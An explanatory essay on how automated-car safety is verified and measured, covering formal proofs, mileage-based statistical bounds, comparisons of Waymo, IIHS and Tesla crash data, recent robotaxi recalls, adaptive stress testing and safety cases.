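AI is making proofs easier to produce. AI wrote Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 network competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

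AI can also write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. Developers of automated cars could use it to prove, after every update, that the code of a safety layer correctly implements its formulas. This would remove one source of crashes. But the formulas would still contain a maximum braking rate that an engineer chose, and a proof about the code can't establish whether a road is too slippery for the car to brake that hard.

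### What a conditional guarantee is good for

Critics can fairly say that a proof with so many conditions does not show that a car is safe. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) accept part of this criticism in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, rating formal methods below both simulation and road tests for the realism of their models. They still defend formal methods because a proof covers every situation within its model, including rare ones that tests would probably miss, and because a small software update often needs only a small change to the proof.

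If engineers write the assumptions down, they also know what to monitor while the car is driving. If the car ends a time step outside the area predicted for it, the vehicle model is wrong, perhaps because of ice. If a nearby road user accelerates harder than the assumed limit, the car can widen its prediction for that road user, as Koschi and Althoff's program does. A simple timer detects a late calculation. In each case the car can slow down, leave more room or start its fail-safe manoeuvre. A network trained without explicit assumptions may also fail on ice, but engineers have no stated limit to compare with the car's behaviour.

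Some warnings come too late to help, since a car may not detect how little grip it has until it brakes hard. Monitoring perception is harder still. A disagreement between camera and lidar can reveal an error, but not if both miss a pedestrian. A monitor may also give no warning if the specification is wrong. In the conflict between rules that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, a monitor that only checked whether the software followed its rules would have found nothing wrong.

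Zhao and colleagues also argue that formal verification makes liability easier to determine, because investigators can work through a fixed series of logical questions after a crash. They consider it unclear whether investigators could do the same for a car whose developer relied on sampled tests. Suppose a verified car's safety layer assumes that other vehicles brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the car hits one that braked at 10 m/s². The recorded data would show which assumption failed, but the driver in front would not necessarily be to blame, since they may have had every right to brake that hard. Investigators would then have to ask who chose 8 m/s², and whether that person had measured how often real drivers exceed it.

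## What tests and road records can show

Engineers have to learn from driving on real roads how often a proof's assumptions fail. But serious crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can travel a long way without one.

### How many miles are enough

If an event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about

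r = 3 / n

Bouton and colleagues' masked policy made 10,000 turns in simulation without a collision. With 95% confidence, its collision rate is therefore at most 3 in 10,000 turns, which is three times the rate the mask was meant to permit. At any higher rate, a run of 10,000 turns would include at least one collision more than 95% of the time. The same calculation applies to cars tested on the road.

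*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. US traffic deaths then stood at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2, the required distance is 250 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver or safety operator in the car.

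Waymo has covered the distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. The L.A. Times describes a San Francisco crash that involved at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo and killed one person, and an Arizona crash in which a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If these were the only two deaths in the 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national rate of 1.2. Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would give zero deaths and an upper bound of 1.1. But the human rate would then have to exclude deaths that the driver did not cause, so it would also be lower than 1.2.

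Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and drove about 100 million more in the following six months. At that pace, 8 billion miles would take 40 years. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and compares more common kinds of crash instead.

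### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's published percentages imply the following counts for its 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The counts include every crash of each kind, regardless of who was at fault. The first row includes only three serious crashes, so chance could have affected it, but not by enough to change the conclusion. A fleet that averaged 8.8 such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about one time in 40, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure.

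The expected numbers are more open to dispute, because nobody recorded how people would have driven the same trips. Waymo constructs them in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
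4. For the any-injury category only, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police.

When two human drivers collide, the national statistics include one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number is a common mistake that makes it look almost twice as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as it is.

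The fourth step is an estimate, and it raises Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons are not adjusted for underreporting, although some human crashes of these kinds probably go unreported too.

The third step matters because the human crash rates vary so much between cities. The expected rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so more than half of the 58 expected crashes come from San Francisco. An error in that city's benchmark would affect the whole result, but only a very large error would reverse it. Even if the San Francisco figure were double the true rate, the overall reduction would still be about 93%.

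Waymo's advantage also depends on the kind of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with 404 expected, and in 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car can avoid most junction crashes by driving cautiously, but it can do much less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

### An insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

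This is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because IIHS counted every crash that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's figure even though the IIHS data end 18 months earlier.

The IIHS researchers had to decide case by case which crashes a human driver would have reported. Automated-car companies must report incidents that most drivers would ignore, and until a 2025 rule change these could include scraping the underside of the car on the way into a car park. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' vehicles with the automation engaged, IIHS judged only 22% reportable. It excluded, for example, a crash after which someone complained of pain but left the scene. Other researchers might classify some crashes differently, but at least the classification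 was not Waymo's own.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Some of the gap may come from Waymo's weighting towards the parts of the city where it drives most, and some from the inclusion of minor crashes. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

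IIHS also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is evidence against the suspicion that automated cars cause rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. Needless braking could still cause some crashes, but not enough for Waymo's cars to be rear-ended more often than cars driven by humans.

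### Tesla in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in the summer of 2025, appears at first to crash much more often than human drivers. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles by November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles, or once every 200,000 after allowing for unreported ones. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by February 2026.

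Two faults in the comparison make Tesla look worse. Tesla's count includes minor contacts that no driver would report, and the figure of one crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate for crashes rather than for vehicles involved in crashes, which would be about one per 300,000 miles.

Applying IIHS's 22% figure to Tesla's 14 crashes gives roughly three reportable crashes, or about 3.9 per million miles, almost the same as the 4.06 IIHS found for human drivers. With only three crashes, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles. The 22% may also be too low for Tesla, because it comes from years when companies had to report more of their trivial incidents. The Austin data therefore do not show whether Tesla's cars crashed more often or less often than human drivers.

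Another flaw in the evidence favours Tesla, because the cars in the early record carried a safety monitor who could intervene, and nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented. Tesla withheld the descriptions of its crashes until May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded from them that the automated system was not at fault in most cases, though it found a few worrying ones.

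A fairer comparison is with Waymo, which reports to the same regulator. Tesla's 14 crashes amount to about 17 per million miles. The L.A. Times puts Waymo at fewer than six per million miles in 2026, down from about 57 in 2023. The 2025 change in the reporting rules may explain some of that fall, but the new rules also applied to most of Tesla's Austin driving. The figures suggest that Tesla's early service had about three times as many reportable contacts per mile as Waymo's, even with monitors on board.

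Tesla has since published figures for cars without a monitor. They drove 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, two-thirds of those miles in Austin, and injured nobody, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions over that distance. If its cars had injury collisions at the same rate, the chance of having none would be about one in 9,000.

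But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a collision that sent someone to hospital, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. A similar rule would have removed most of the 78 serious Waymo crashes described earlier. Tesla's count of zero is persuasive only if its estimate for human drivers leaves out the same kinds of crash. Either way, it is very weak evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, because Tesla expected human drivers to hit only 0.52 of them, and a fleet with that rate would have a 59% chance of hitting none.

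In early December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was not clear whether the total included miles with a supervisor. Without knowing that, we cannot yet use the total to calculate a crash rate.

### What the averages leave open

Critics of Waymo's record mostly accept the arithmetic but question how widely the result applies. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz notes, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Waymo replies that its human benchmark comes from drivers in the same places, who face the same streets and weather. That makes the comparison fair for those cities, but it does not predict how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. Even within those cities, the match is incomplete, because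 crash rates are higher late at night and the public mileage data do not show when people drove.

The choice of benchmark is also disputed. The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so a company might reasonably be held to a higher standard. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is now, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study does not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

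Waymo also changes its software often, and the totals combine every version since the service began. According to NHTSA, Waymo introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall in a release on 20 August 2025 and replaced that release on 5 November. Waymo responds that recent miles dominate the total, and 37% of the miles do date from the first half of 2026. At that year's pace, a version used for 11 weeks covers about 43 million miles. Human drivers would have about nine serious crashes over that distance, which is enough to tell whether the version is much safer than they are. But they would cause only about half a death, so each version is replaced before it has driven far enough to measure its death rate.

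These numbers measure a whole service, including its sensors, maps, validation layer and remote staff, and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. They don't isolate the policy trained by reinforcement learning. In five of Tesla's reported crashes, the policy was not driving because a remote operator had taken control of the car, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which cites Electrek. Waymo says its remote staff only advise the car, but that advice can also prevent a crash or, as with the school bus in Austin, lead the car into a violation. Keeping cars off the road in bad weather can also improve a company's record without any change to the policy.

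### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April.

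The car detected the water but responded wrongly, and Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles that might do the same. Its first remedy used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood, but did not correct how they responded to water. SFist (2026) reported that two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

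Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem with smoke. On 20 June, one of its empty cars drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that nobody had yet marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with a remote employee's guidance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox found no other such event but still recalled all 105 cars. NHTSA had recently asked companies to improve how their cars respond to emergencies, according to Campbell's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (2026).

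Waymo has had repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes. It paused freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three Waymos entered the same closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars deliberately slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

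At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

These accounts report no injuries from the floods, smoke or closed lanes, so these incidents barely affect the crash statistics. The freeway incidents could not have affected Waymo's main comparison anyway, because it covers only surface streets. A regulator can therefore call the cars an imminent hazard on freeways without contradicting the finding that their injury rate in the city is 82% below that of human drivers.

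A fault like this could also be deadly and still go unnoticed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a flooded fast road once in 20 million miles, always drives in, and kills someone one time in ten. The fault alone would cause a death every 200 million miles, over 40% of the national rate for all causes. Yet there would be about a one in four chance that no such death occurred in 271 million miles.

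The formula behind that calculation assumes that events are independent, which is more accurate for human drivers than for a fleet. One person's misjudging a flooded road doesn't mean the next driver will, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, as the three at Burlingame did. A single storm or badly marked closure can therefore cause several crashes in one night after years of good results.

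### Making rare failures happen in a test

Since waiting for rare failures takes too long, engineers search for them. In *adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and colleagues first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, a second program tries to make the system under test fail. At each step, it chooses disturbances such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. It looks for the sequence of disturbances x that leads to a collision and maximises

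log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability of each disturbance in ordinary traffic. Without this term, the program would find absurd crashes, such as a pedestrian who sprints sideways into the car at 40 km/h. With it, the program looks for the most likely way to fail. Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing in 2018, and used RL to train the program that chose the disturbances. It earned reward for likely disturbances and lost reward if the simulation ended without a collision.

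This finds weaknesses but doesn't show how often they would cause collisions. To estimate that, testers can use *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in simulation and then corrects the result for the change. Suppose one driver in 100,000 cuts in dangerously, and the car under test hits 5% of those who do. The true rate is one collision in 2 million encounters, so testers would need 10 million encounters, on average, to see five collisions. If the simulator makes one driver in ten cut in, they need only 1,000. Because cut-ins are now 10,000 times as common as in reality, each collision counts as 1/10,000 of a collision, and the estimate is still one in 2 million.

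It is hard to know which events to make more common, and when. In real traffic, a crash may require several drivers in succession to make unusual moves. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues used RL to train the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make such moves. Crashes are too rare here for ordinary RL to learn from, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued. Feng's team addressed this with *dense reinforcement learning*, which removes the uneventful states from the training data, much as Gigaflow's filter does, and connects the critical ones directly to each other.

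The trained traffic behaves normally most of the time and attacks only where doing so is informative. Feng and colleagues used it to test a real automated car on test tracks, where the car responded to simulated vehicles around it. They report that the method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At the upper end, that would reduce 8 billion miles of driving to 80,000.

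Such an estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the traffic model assumes, the car will crash in them three times as often as the test predicted. Accelerated testing also cannot reveal a failure in floodwater if the simulator has no water. *TeraSim* (2025), an open-source simulator by Haowei Sun and colleagues, is partly an attempt to address these limits. It generates a wider range of events so that testers can find failures they had not anticipated, as well as estimate crash rates. It can still combine only the kinds of road user and event that its designers included.

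### Safety cases and approval

Because no single test or record is enough, developers combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim is usually that the system presents no unreasonable risk. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones about particular hazards, sets a criterion for each, and attaches evidence such as test results, proofs or crash data. A reviewer can then see which evidence supports each claim and which claims have none.

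Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before a major software update, a new vehicle or an expansion into a new area. The criteria are meant to show that the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will drive and reduces known risks, and that the company has monitoring in place to catch new ones. A steering committee and a safety board assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, Waymo checks these predictions against its crash record.

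Monitoring worked quickly in the flood recall. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the accident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. But the earlier review had not prevented the release of a car that would drive into water it had already detected. A safety case can include evidence only about hazards that someone has identified. The developer also writes the case, chooses the thresholds and decides whether it has met them, so outsiders have good reason to want to inspect it.

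Regulators are starting to ask manufacturers to argue that their systems are safe. UN Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping and relies heavily on numerical tests. The broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which negotiators prepared for adoption in 2026, is built around such an argument, called a safety case. It also calls for tests on tracks and public roads, monitoring after approval, and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. This approach suits systems whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it depends on authorities having the expertise to challenge a manufacturer's argument.

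The United States has no comparable federal approval. NHTSA aims to finish national competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. California revised its rules in April 2026 to give its motor vehicle department new means of enforcement and a larger role in collecting data, according to a California State Assembly briefing (2026).

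Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but still don't require them to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Zoox had ten reportable crashes, but IIHS couldn't tell whether that was many or few for the distance driven.
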